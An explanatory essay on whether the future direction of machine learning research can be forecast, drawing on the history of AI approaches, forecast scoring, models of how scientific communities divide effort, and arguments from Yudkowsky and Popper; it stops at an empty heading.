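# Can the long-term direction of machine learning research be predicted from what researchers now find promising?

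## What does it mean to predict the direction of machine learning research?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data, instead of following instructions that a person has written out in full. It overlaps with artificial intelligence (AI), the wider attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, and it now supplies nearly all of that field's working systems. An *approach* is a family of methods that a research community builds on, and the *leading approach* is the one that currently has the best results and the largest share of research effort. The lead has changed repeatedly since the 1950s, at least once returning to an approach that most of the field had given up. Students picking a thesis topic, funders and companies have to guess which approach will lead next.

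### The main approaches

In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules, and a program applies logic to them. Two leading figures in the field, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, argued that a system with enough structured facts and premises would eventually arrive at broad intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Industry used symbolic AI in the form of expert systems, for which an engineer interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as if-then rules. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) counts Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood diseases, among the early demonstrations of this approach. Getting reliable rules out of experts could take years, and large rule collections broke easily.

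A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from data. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the first famous one, the perceptron, in 1957. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a perceptron machine with 400 light sensors that sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes and adjusted its coefficients after each mistake. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to relate every position in a sequence to the others. Most large language models, which learn by predicting text, use this design.

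Other approaches have led the field or come close. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with probabilities attached to the links. A support vector machine separates classes by the widest possible margin. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Researchers can train neural networks this way too, so they have combined the two approaches as often as they have treated them as alternatives.

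Roughly, the lead passed as follows.

| Period | Leading approach | Also active |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to mid-1960s | Neural networks (perceptron) | Symbolic AI, reinforcement learning |
| Mid-1960s to 1970s | Symbolic AI | Pattern recognition, neural networks |
| 1980s | Expert systems, a form of symbolic AI | Neural networks, early machine learning |
| 1990s | Disputed: Bayesian networks or neural networks | Expert systems, support vector machines |
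| 2000s | Support vector machines | Neural networks, Bayesian networks, evolutionary algorithms |
| 2012 to late 2010s | Deep learning | Reinforcement learning, Bayesian methods |
| Late 2010s to 2026 | Transformers, a form of deep learning | Other neural network designs, reinforcement learning |

The table simplifies the history. For example, Hardt and Recht note that pattern recognition journals flourished in the 1970s, while symbolic researchers held the name "artificial intelligence". The table is based mainly on a decade-by-decade list in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), and other sources divide the periods differently. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared citations to symbolic and neural network publications. It found symbolic work ahead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s and neural networks clearly ahead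 from the mid-1990s, whereas Hao assigns the 1990s to Bayesian networks. The search terms in *Neurons Spike Back* include neither Bayesian networks nor support vector machines, so its comparison could not have shown either approach ahead.

Expert systems are just as hard to date. Hao places their dominance in the 1980s, and Dhar places it between the late 1960s and the late 1980s. In *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, Borges and Cajueiro (2023) used a statistical method to sort abstracts from a collection of 168,757 publications by topic. They found that expert systems peaked in the 1990s, at 17.42% of publications, compared with about 1.53% now. Their later date is probably due partly to their sample. Only one of their 25 journals and conferences goes back before 1990, and one of the largest, *Expert Systems with Applications*, starts in 1992.

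### Three meanings of "direction"

A forecast about direction may be about where researchers put their effort, which methods get the best results, or which methods people still use decades later. These differ more often than one might expect.

In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points, at a time when most vision researchers were working on something else. Research effort in a field can also shrink while its results improve. By Borges and Cajueiro's count, computer vision topics fell from between a quarter and a third of publications in the 1990s to about a tenth recently, although deep learning had made vision systems far better in the meantime. Deep learning had replaced much of the work of designing visual features by hand. For the early decades, "best results" is hard to define, because the first widely used benchmarks (shared datasets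 or tasks with a fixed score for comparing methods) appeared only in the late 1980s.

An approach can *endure* in a strong sense, by keeping the lead, or in a weak sense, by staying in use, perhaps as part of something else. Hardt and Recht consider today's practice "surprisingly similar to pattern classification of the 1960s". For example, the perceptron's correction after each mistake is a case of the stochastic gradient method, in which a program adjusts its parameters a little after each example or small batch. Modern systems still do most of their training with this method. Someone who dismissed neural networks in 1970 was right that they would not lead the field for the next two decades, but wrong to expect that they would not endure.

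### The level of description

Whether a forecast succeeds also depends heavily on how specifically it names what will last. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) studied 7,650 papers from ten conferences on natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, held between 2020 and 2023. They tracked the general term "language model" separately from the names of specific models. The share of papers using the general term rose from 35% at the first conference to 84% at the last.

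The specific models mentioned at conferences changed substantially within three years. At one conference in late 2020, Google's BERT and its descendants accounted for 55% of all mentions of specific models, recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence step by step) for 20%, and OpenAI's GPT family for 5%. At the same conference in 2023, GPT had 30%, BERT 25% and recurrent networks 2%. The overlap between conferences, measured by Jaccard similarity (what two collections share divided by everything in either), was usually 71% to 86% from one conference to the next, but it was 45% to 56% after two years and 24% to 31% after three.

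But BERT and GPT are both transformers, as are T5 and LLaMA, which had risen to 12% and 7% of mentions by 2023. Transformers therefore had at least 60% of the mentions in 2020 and at least 74% in 2023. A forecaster who predicted in 2020 that BERT would stay in the lead would have been wrong within three years. A forecast that transformers would lead would have been right, as would the almost risk-free forecast that neural networks would lead. Direction can also mean a trend across designs, such as scaling, which means improving systems with more computation, data and parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged.

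The same data show that a model can stop leading research and still remain in use. In the quarter of papers that used the term "language model" most, BERT's share of model mentions fell from 56.0% to 19.2% between 2020 and 2023. In the quarter that used it least, where models are mostly tools for some other purpose, BERT's share stayed above 40% and rose slightly.

### Signs of promise

Testing whether what researchers find promising predicts the field's later direction requires a record of what looked promising at the time. The most direct record is the opinions researchers stated in surveys or published remarks, though they face few consequences for being wrong.

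Funding shows which research people find promising enough to pay for, but those people may be only a few officials. Cardon and colleagues report that between 1964 and 1974, a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money given out by the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That share is better evidence of what ARPA favored than of what researchers elsewhere believed.

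Paper counts cover many more people, but they have the same gaps as the archive they draw on. The archive Hao used begins in 1993 and holds only a fraction of each year's work. Word counts are also an imperfect measure of how much work is done on a subject. Zhu and Rzeszotarski found that by late 2023 the average paper used the term "language model" 168% more often than the growing share of papers on the subject would explain, while mentions of specific models per paper had not risen. Some of the growth in the term's use may therefore be fashion.

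Review scores, the marks that referees give a submitted paper, are useful because they are given before anyone knows the outcome, but they apply to single ideas and only indirectly to whole approaches. Bets are rarer, but unlike most published opinions about the future of AI, they require both sides to agree on a date and on what would settle the question.

### Scoring a forecast

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without defining a high-IQ machine, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to interpret how often they were right. Getting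 half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

A forecast about machine learning can be scored if it gives a date, a countable outcome and a probability, as in "At the main natural language processing conference of 2035, more than half of the accepted papers will use transformers; probability 70%." The score still needs a comparison, because a forecaster can build a good record by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a naive baseline, such as an extension of the previous trend.

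Two baselines suit this subject. The *persistence forecast* is that the approach leading today will still lead at the later date. The other is the guess that leaders are replaced about every ten years, based on Hao's remark that every decade has essentially had a different reigning technique. This guess does not specify a successor. One can turn it into probabilities by giving the leader a one-in-ten chance of losing its place each year. Its chance of still leading after *h* years is then 0.9 to the power *h*, or 59% after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty.

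The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. On Hao's list, extended with neural networks still leading in the 2020s, the leader changed at five of the six steps from one decade to the next between the 1960s and the 2020s. A persistence forecast stated with certainty therefore averages 0.83, and the ten-year guess averages 0.17.

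Cardon and colleagues use a coarser division, into symbolic AI and neural networks. If we check which was ahead every ten years from 1960 to 2020, the leader kept its place in four of the six intervals. The two baselines score almost the same, 0.33 for persistence and 0.32 for the ten-year guess. Giving the leader a two-in-three chance each time would have scored 0.22, but picking that probability takes hindsight.

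Six steps are a very small sample, and a list with one entry per decade will inevitably make periods of dominance look about a decade long. Still, the choice between fine and coarse categories changes the scores more than most forecasting skill could. The forecast horizon also matters. With coarse categories, a thirty-year persistence forecast fails from every starting point between 1960 and 1990.

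### Why famous failures mislead

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky both cited two confident predictions about technology that went wrong. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird (2020) agreed with much of their conclusion but objected that the examples were probably not a random sample. Ord and Yudkowsky, he argued, either went looking for failures or already knew of some that suited their point.

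Suppose experts have made a thousand confident forecasts. There would be ten failures to quote if 99% of the forecasts were right, and 990 if only 1% were. A writer who needs four good examples of failed forecasts could find them in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts are right. The examples do refute the idea that confident experts are never wrong, which Aird grants is worth refuting.

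Retelling can also make a forecast look worse than it was. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing one. But when someone asked him at the time what he meant, he said ten percent. Events with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, so without more of Fermi's predictions nobody can tell whether he was badly calibrated or unlucky. One reader replied to Aird that a forecast with misleading wording does the same damage as a wrong one. That seems a fair complaint about how experts talk, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

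Selection also works in the other direction. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting is feasible list prescient examples, while those who think it hopeless list blunders. Either side rarely cites the forecast that this year's leading approach will still lead next year, though it is usually correct. A fairer sample follows a rule fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, such as including every answer to one survey or every dated prediction in one volume.

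## Why do researchers work on the approach that looks most promising?

Researchers in machine learning mostly pick their own problems, within limits that supervisors, employers and funders set. Many pick the leading approach because they think it is the best one. Career incentives usually favor the leading approach too, but they can also push people out of a crowded approach and into a neglected one. The balance between these pressures matters for prediction because it determines whether anyone is already working on the approach that will lead next.

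### One researcher's choice

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, argue that people who work on neural networks care mainly about what works. Biological neurons transform each incoming signal before adding the signals up, whereas artificial neurons add first. Copying the biological order would often mean changing only one line of code, but few researchers do it because they aren't trying to imitate the brain. Transformers aren't modeled on anything biological, and they now regularly outperform networks whose design was based partly on studies of the visual cortex.

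What is best for the field may still be a poor choice for a particular researcher. Someone with ten years' experience of one method knows which of its problems are ready to be solved, but would be a beginner at another method. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, discusses how hard it is in practice to move scientists between methods, and therefore stresses planned training. Tools and data also affect the choice. Deep learning libraries are essentially programs for calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. A researcher whose idea fits that scheme can test it quickly on a public dataset. Otherwise, they may have to write the software and collect the data first.

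How long researchers can wait for results also affects which approach they choose. The organization theorist James March distinguished *exploitation*, refining what one already does well, from *exploration*, trying something uncertain that may turn out better. Suppose a researcher writes three papers a year with a familiar method. Learning a new method takes a year, during which the researcher writes no papers. The new method then has a one-in-five chance of allowing six papers a year, and if it fails, the researcher returns to the old method and three papers a year. Over *T* years, keeping the old method gives 3*T* papers, and trying the new one gives 3.6(*T* − 1) on average. The two are equal at six years. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract would therefore do better to keep the old method, while someone with twenty secure years ahead would gain about eight papers on average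 by trying the new one.

Machine learning researchers who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted to deep learning more slowly than others, although on this reasoning they should have been the first to explore. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) found this in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, which followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They measured each person's persistence by how similar in meaning the new papers were to the earlier ones. The established researchers had more to lose, since the shift to deep learning reduced the value of the expertise that had made them successful.

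After deep learning took off, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences, but also with a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Before 2013, persistence had no clear relation to citations. A researcher whose employer counts papers therefore had a reason to continue the same work, even while the field was moving away from it. These are only small associations, and all the measured variables together explained about 3% of the variation in citation rank.

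Credit for being first complicates the choice of approach. Under the *priority rule*, the first scientist to document a finding gets most of the prestige, prizes and job offers, and whoever comes second gets little. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes scientists losing sleep over the fear that someone will "scoop" them. That fear gives researchers a reason to avoid a crowded approach, where many rivals may be close to the same result, and to choose small, safe projects they can finish quickly.

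### Does risk pay?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied how often scientists in biomedical chemistry take risks and what they get for it. They used 6,455,756 article abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. They then classified every link in each new article. A *repeat* link joined two chemicals that earlier articles had joined, a *new* link joined two known chemicals for the first time, and a *jump* involved a chemical that had not appeared before.

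Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These proportions hardly changed over the period, even though possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of the possible links were surely worthless, but the stable proportions still suggest that scientists weren't responding much to the growing number of opportunities.

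Among published articles, riskier ones received more citations on average: 8.38 for articles with only repeat links, 11.00 for those with a new link, and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of project fails to produce an article. To match the expected citations of a repeat project, a project seeking a new link must produce an article at least 76% as often (8.38 divided by 11.00), and one seeking a new chemical at least 65% as often. If 80% of repeat projects led to an article, the other two kinds would need success rates of about 61% and 52%.

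Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects do that well, and concluded that a scientist who wants citations should usually choose safer ones. But their data contain only published work, so this conclusion rests on a plausible guess about the projects that failed. They suggested that scientists who do take risks hope for exceptional recognition. As evidence, they found that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had used new links and new chemicals more often than other authors. But a list of winners also leaves out the scientists who took the same risks and failed.

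This study is only indirect evidence about machine learning. Linking two known chemicals for the first time is more like trying a known neural network on a new dataset than like abandoning neural networks altogether. If the extra citations barely compensate researchers for the smaller risk, they presumably compensate them even less reliably for the larger one. But a failed experiment wastes less time when it takes days on a computer rather than months in a laboratory.

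### How a community divides its labor

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked whether a community of sensible people would make the mistake of all working on the approach that looks best, leaving nobody to work on the second best. He imagined chemists in 1787 who agree that the evidence favors one theory over its rival by 0.51 to 0.49. If they all work on the favored theory, each acts reasonably, but the community neglects a theory that is almost as likely to be right.

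Kitcher accepted that a chemist can believe one theory and work on its rival, but pointed out that someone who cares only about personally finding the truth has no reason to work on the theory more likely to be false. There is a reason when other people are also working on the problem, because an additional researcher may contribute more to a theory that few people are studying.

He modeled each method's chance of success when *n* people work on it as *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people are added. Each additional person raises the chance by less than the one before.

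Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two approaches, A and B. If *n* people work on an approach, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − *e*^(−*n*/20)) for A and 0.4(1 − *e*^(−*n*/20)) for B. Everyone agrees that A is twice as promising. The approaches succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failure. Kitcher instead assumed, to keep the algebra short, that two methods never both succeed. Each approach carries a prize of credit, which the people working on it share equally if it succeeds.

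| Researchers on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 79.5% | 0% | 79.5% | 0.79% of a prize | none there |
| 90 / 10 | 79.1% | 15.7% | 82.4% | 0.88% | 1.57% |
| 72 / 28 | 77.8% | 30.1% | 84.5% | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| 70 / 30 | 77.6% | 31.1% | 84.5% | 1.11% | 1.04% |
| 50 / 50 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 83.2% | 1.47% | 0.73% |

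If everyone works on A, the community has about a 79% chance of success, and the hundredth person adds only 0.03 percentage points. Moving that person to B would raise the community's chance by about 0.4 points, because B would occasionally succeed where A fails. A 70/30 split between A and B raises the chance to about 85%, and the best split is 68/32.

Self-interest is enough to bring this about, because the first person to move from A to B raises their expected share of the prize from 0.79% to 1.95%. The advantage of moving shrinks as others follow. At a 72/28 split, nobody can gain by switching, and the community's chance of success is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible. Kitcher similarly concluded that a community of "ruthless egoists" may do better than one whose members all follow the best evidence.

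The example also shows that how researchers divide their effort can differ from what they believe. Twenty-eight people work on B although none of them thinks it is the better approach, so someone who inferred opinions from paper counts would wrongly conclude that 28% of researchers favor B.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens applied the same reasoning to the priority rule, which rewards only the first person to make a discovery. He treated reward schemes as ways to divide resources among research programs, and argued that the priority rule divides them efficiently in certain situations. The clearest cases are races with a definite end, such as the search for the structure of DNA, where a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

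### What breaks the result

The 72/28 split assumes that people are rewarded only for success. Most researchers also need to publish steadily, and a familiar approach lets them do so more reliably. Suppose each person on A also gets a sure reward worth 1% of a prize, roughly what they could expect from the prize itself. B then attracts three people instead of 28, and the chance of at least one success falls to 80.5%.

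Reviewers can have a similar effect. Bao and colleagues describe conference committees whose members formed their standards under the established approach, and cite studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals. They expect funders to adjust to a new approach later than conferences do, so a researcher who switches early may satisfy conference reviewers but not funders. If the same reviewers judge work on both approaches and give half as much credit for success on B, about seven self-interested researchers choose B instead of 28, and the community's chance of success is about 82%.

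Misjudging the odds causes the same problem. If everyone thinks B has at most a 20% chance of success when the true maximum is 40%, the split is again about 93/7. If they think the maximum is below about 16%, nobody leaves A. Kitcher granted that people don't know such probabilities exactly, and treated them as an idealized version of the ordinary feeling that too many people are working on something. That seems reasonable for two methods with long records, but much less so for an approach that few people have tried, and changes in the lead often involve such an approach.

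Poor evidence makes the misjudgment worse. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, because confirming someone else's result brings little credit. Kitcher and Strevens, in defending the rule, assume that reported successes are real. When they aren't, researchers may crowd onto an approach because of results that wouldn't replicate.

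Some approaches also need a critical mass. Kitcher considered a second curve, on which an approach's chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as more people join. Suppose the example uses this curve and each approach needs thirty people to reach its full potential. If everyone works on A, a lone researcher who moves to B lowers their expected share of the prize from 0.8% to 0.13%, so nobody moves, even though a 67/33 split would raise the community's chance of success from 80% to 88%. But if eight people move together, each can expect 0.88%, and others then gain by joining them until the split reaches 67/33.

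Kitcher's remedy was "a certain amount of local autocracy", in which a laboratory head can move a whole group to a different approach. An approach like B may therefore attract few people for a long time and then gain many quickly, and this could happen because one director or funder decides to back it. Forecasters who track only the number of people working on B would get no warning.

### When everyone hears everything

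Researchers judge an approach's odds of success partly from one another's results, so their choices depend on whose results they hear about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* counts the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 simulations of this process among the first of their kind in the philosophy of science. Zollman's simulated researchers choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each uses the method that currently looks better, observes how well it does, and shares the result with their contacts. When everyone hears from everyone, the community agrees sooner but settles on the worse method more often than when each researcher hears from only a few others.

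An early run of bad luck can stop research on the better method. Suppose researchers know that an old method works half the time, but don't know that a new one works 55% of the time. Five groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their fifty trials and drop the method when it has worked in fewer than half, there is about a 20% chance that all five drop it. They then collect no further evidence that could correct the mistake. If each group sees only its own ten trials, it has a 26% chance of dropping the method, but the chance that all five do so is about 0.1%.

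The drawback of isolation is that, on average, a quarter of the isolated groups go back to the worse method and don't learn of the others' success. Isolation also helps only when the methods are so close that luck can hide which is better. Machine learning is close to fully connected because researchers share results through preprints and public leaderboards. The field should therefore be quick to adopt a method with a large advantage, but it should also be prone to giving up too early on one whose advantage is small or slow to appear. This can happen even before imitation starts an information cascade, in which people disregard their own evidence.

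*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) went further by simulating scientists who began with no knowledge of the odds. The scientists moved over a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represented one combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height represented the importance of what that combination could reveal. The grid was mostly flat but had two hills. *Followers* preferred squares that others had already visited and that were higher than their own, while *mavericks* preferred unvisited squares.

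Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 runs out of 100, after 80 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both only 12% of the time. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the squares on the hills. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, a bigger increase than Weisberg and Muldoon thought ten people could have contributed directly. They concluded that a few mavericks make the followers more productive, and that a mixture of the two would be best if being a maverick costs more.

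The claim that mavericks make followers more productive rested on a programming error. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found that the program used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule had "greater than". On flat ground, followers therefore moved back and forth indefinitely between two equally high squares. Because followers were stuck in this way, mavericks seemed to stimulate them.

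With the rule corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% alongside 50 mavericks, so the whole improvement in mixed communities came from the mavericks' exploring. Alexander and colleagues also found another error, which kept the independent scientists in Weisberg and Muldoon's comparison group standing still 98% of the time on flat ground and so made the mavericks look faster by comparison.

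Other philosophers have tried to defend the idea or test how much it depends on details. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed implausible modeling choices and built a different landscape model in which a mixture of followers and explorers does help, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the original results in another programming language, but small changes to the rules of movement altered them considerably. Kitcher's and Strevens's models also behave in qualitatively different ways when two key assumptions are slightly weakened, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a University of Pennsylvania page on Weisberg's project.

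The models can show that a mechanism is possible. For example, sharing credit equally can spread researchers across approaches, and open communication can end exploration too soon. But the models can't be used to estimate what share of machine learning researchers should work on something other than transformers, because any percentage they produce, including the 68/32 split above, comes from their assumptions.

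### The case for concentration

Defenders of concentration can use the same example. In it, sixty researchers are enough to bring A to 95% of its potential, so adding more people soon makes little difference. Suppose instead that both approaches need five times as many people for the same progress, so that 100 replaces 20 in the formulas. Putting all 100 researchers on A is then the best arrangement, with a 51% chance of success compared with 46% for a 70/30 split. Self-interested researchers would also stay on A, because the first to leave would exchange an expected 0.51% of a prize for 0.40%.

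Machine learning often seems to be like this. Scaling takes large teams and expensive equipment, which a divided field would have to pay for more than once. And when different areas share a design, an improvement found in one is immediately worth trying in the others. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that by 2022 transformers led the main rankings in image classification and speech recognition as well as in language, and that vision researchers found they could now easily read papers on language.

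Weisberg and Muldoon point out that most discoveries open further questions instead of ending the search. Newcomers to a successful approach may therefore still earn credit years after the first discovery, so the approach's popularity doesn't show that researchers have miscalculated.

Fishman and Hancox-Li are less enthusiastic about unification. Physicists look for a unified account partly because all matter consists of the same few kinds of particle. Fishman and Hancox-Li see no comparable reason to expect one network design to suit every problem. They also worry about path dependency, where early choices limit later ones, and about losing alternative methods.

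The same worry applies to the original example. When work on A carried a sure reward, the community settled with 97% of researchers on A and 3% on B, which gave A a 79% chance of success and B a 6% chance. Judged by results, A would look about fourteen times as promising as B, although with equal and ample effort it would be only twice as promising. The rest of the difference comes from the number of people working on each.

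## If researchers already back the most promising approach, can a change be foreseen?

Suppose researchers have considered all their evidence and think approach A is more likely than approach B to lead the field in ten years. If they knew they would later favor B, they would know that good evidence for B was coming, which would be a reason to favor B now. This suggests that a person can't foresee their own changes of mind, a claim that is nearly right and has a short proof. Concluding that researchers can't foresee a change in the field's direction takes further assumptions, and most of them fit research badly.

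### One person's credence

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a statement. A coherent reasoner is someone whose credences obey the rules of probability, both before and after new evidence. Their credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

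Let *H* be the statement "A will lead in ten years", and let *E* be a possible result of an experiment. The proof in LessWrong Wiki's *Conservation of expected evidence* starts from the fact that *H* can be true together with *E* or without it:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* and *E*) + *P*(*H* and not-*E*)

The probability that *H* and *E* are both true is the probability of *E* times the probability of *H* given *E*, written *P*(*H* | *E*). The same goes for not-*E*, so

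*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(not-*E*) × *P*(*H* | not-*E*)

This is the law of total probability. The left side is the person's credence today. On the right, *P*(*H* | *E*) is the credence they will have if *E* happens, and *P*(*H* | not-*E*) is the credence they will have if it doesn't, so the right side is the weighted average of their possible future credences. An experiment with more than two possible results adds more terms.

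Someone who is 90% sure that the next result will raise their credence in A by two points must therefore accept a 10% chance that the result will lower it by 18 points. Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her there. A researcher makes the same mistake by counting every success of neural networks as evidence for them and every failure only as a sign that they need more data.

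### Three approaches and one experiment

Suppose a researcher gives approaches A, B and C chances of 60%, 25% and 15% of leading in ten years. An experiment next month is equally likely to raise A's chance to 80% or lower it to 40%, for an average of 60%. The effect on B and C depends on what the experiment tests. The table shows two versions of this experiment and a different experiment with uneven odds. In each case, the average chance for each approach, weighted by the odds of each result, equals its starting value.

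| Experiment | Chance of result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests A alone | 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| | 50% | 40% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Tests A against B | 50% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| | 50% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Uneven odds | 40% | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| | 60% | 38% | 41% | 21% |

If the experiment tests A alone, A remains the best guess even after a bad result. If it tests A against B, a researcher who ranks A first today has an even chance of ranking B first next month, or a 60% chance with the uneven odds. A coherent person can therefore think they will *probably* change their mind, as long as the likely result would change their view only slightly and the unlikely result would strongly confirm A.

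Researchers can't be certain that B will overtake A, though. If B were ahead of A after every possible result, B would also be ahead on average, and that average equals their credence today. Since A leads B by 35 points today, the chance that B will overtake it must be below 65%.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares the value of choosing now with the value of choosing after a free experiment. A researcher who chooses now will back A, the best single guess, which has a 60% chance of being the future leader. Waiting for the test of A against B raises the chance of backing the future leader to 62.5%, the average of 80% and 45%. Waiting for the test of A alone gains nothing, because the researcher would choose A after either result. So an experiment can be worth running even if nobody can predict its result, but only if the result could change the choice.

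### Longer horizons

The rule applies to credences in the *same* statement at different times. "A will lead in ten years" and "A will lead in thirty years" are different statements, so a coherent reasoner can believe the first and doubt the second.

Suppose the leading approach in any decade has a 0.6 probability of keeping its lead for another decade. The probability that it keeps the lead for three decades is then 0.6³, or about 0.22. Someone who expects A to lead for the next decade should therefore still see about a 78% chance that it loses the lead within thirty years. Predicting its successor is much harder, because the candidates include B, C and every approach that nobody has invented yet. A might still be the best single guess for the leader in thirty years, especially as an approach can lose the lead and regain it.

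Economists make a similar distinction about prices. Sims argues in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* that changes in competitive asset prices should be close to unpredictable over short periods, but that this doesn't justify assuming the same in long-term projections.

A credence can also move slowly in one direction without breaking the rule. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* questions the advice that people whose credence creeps upward for years should jump to where it is heading. If A has about a 5% chance of losing the lead each year, its chance of holding on for the full ten years is 60% at the start. After one year without a change it is 63%, and after five it is 77%. Usually the credence climbs a little each year, but occasionally A loses the lead and the credence collapses. The climb comes from having fewer years left, since the risk each year stays the same.

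### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from his preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so none can predict history either. He concludes that there can be no theory of historical development to base predictions on, and that "historicism", his name for social theories that aim to predict history from laws of development, therefore fails.

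He supported the claim about knowledge by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but admitted that this wasn't a proof. He said he had a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he eventually published it in 1982.

Popper seems to be right about detailed predictions in machine learning. Anyone who described the transformer in 2012 in enough detail to build one would have invented it then. But a forecast of the field's direction rarely needs that much detail. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

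The same article objects more directly that Popper's claim is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. This doesn't show how much such knowledge there will be, or that nobody can guess what people will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. They can't know those answers, but this doesn't prove that the exam has any such questions.

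The objection is stronger for machine learning than for history in general, because an approach can exist for a long time before it leads the field. Neural networks were more than fifty years old when deep learning took over in 2012. A forecaster in 2000 didn't have to invent anything to predict their return. The forecaster couldn't know how well they would work with far more data and computing power, but could still estimate how likely they were to work well.

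Popper also limited his conclusion. He accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and thought his argument ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. He could therefore accept a forecast such as "if computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, methods that can use more of it will gain on methods that can't." In a review, *Historical Laws*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse said Popper had announced the collapse of historicism prematurely. *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021) also discusses where Popper's critique goes too far.

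Popper's argument does expose a flaw in the example above. Credences of 60%, 25% and 15% add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for an approach that doesn't exist yet. The omission may be small over ten years but probably isn't over thirty, so a forecaster should keep some probability for "none of these".

### Samuelson on prices

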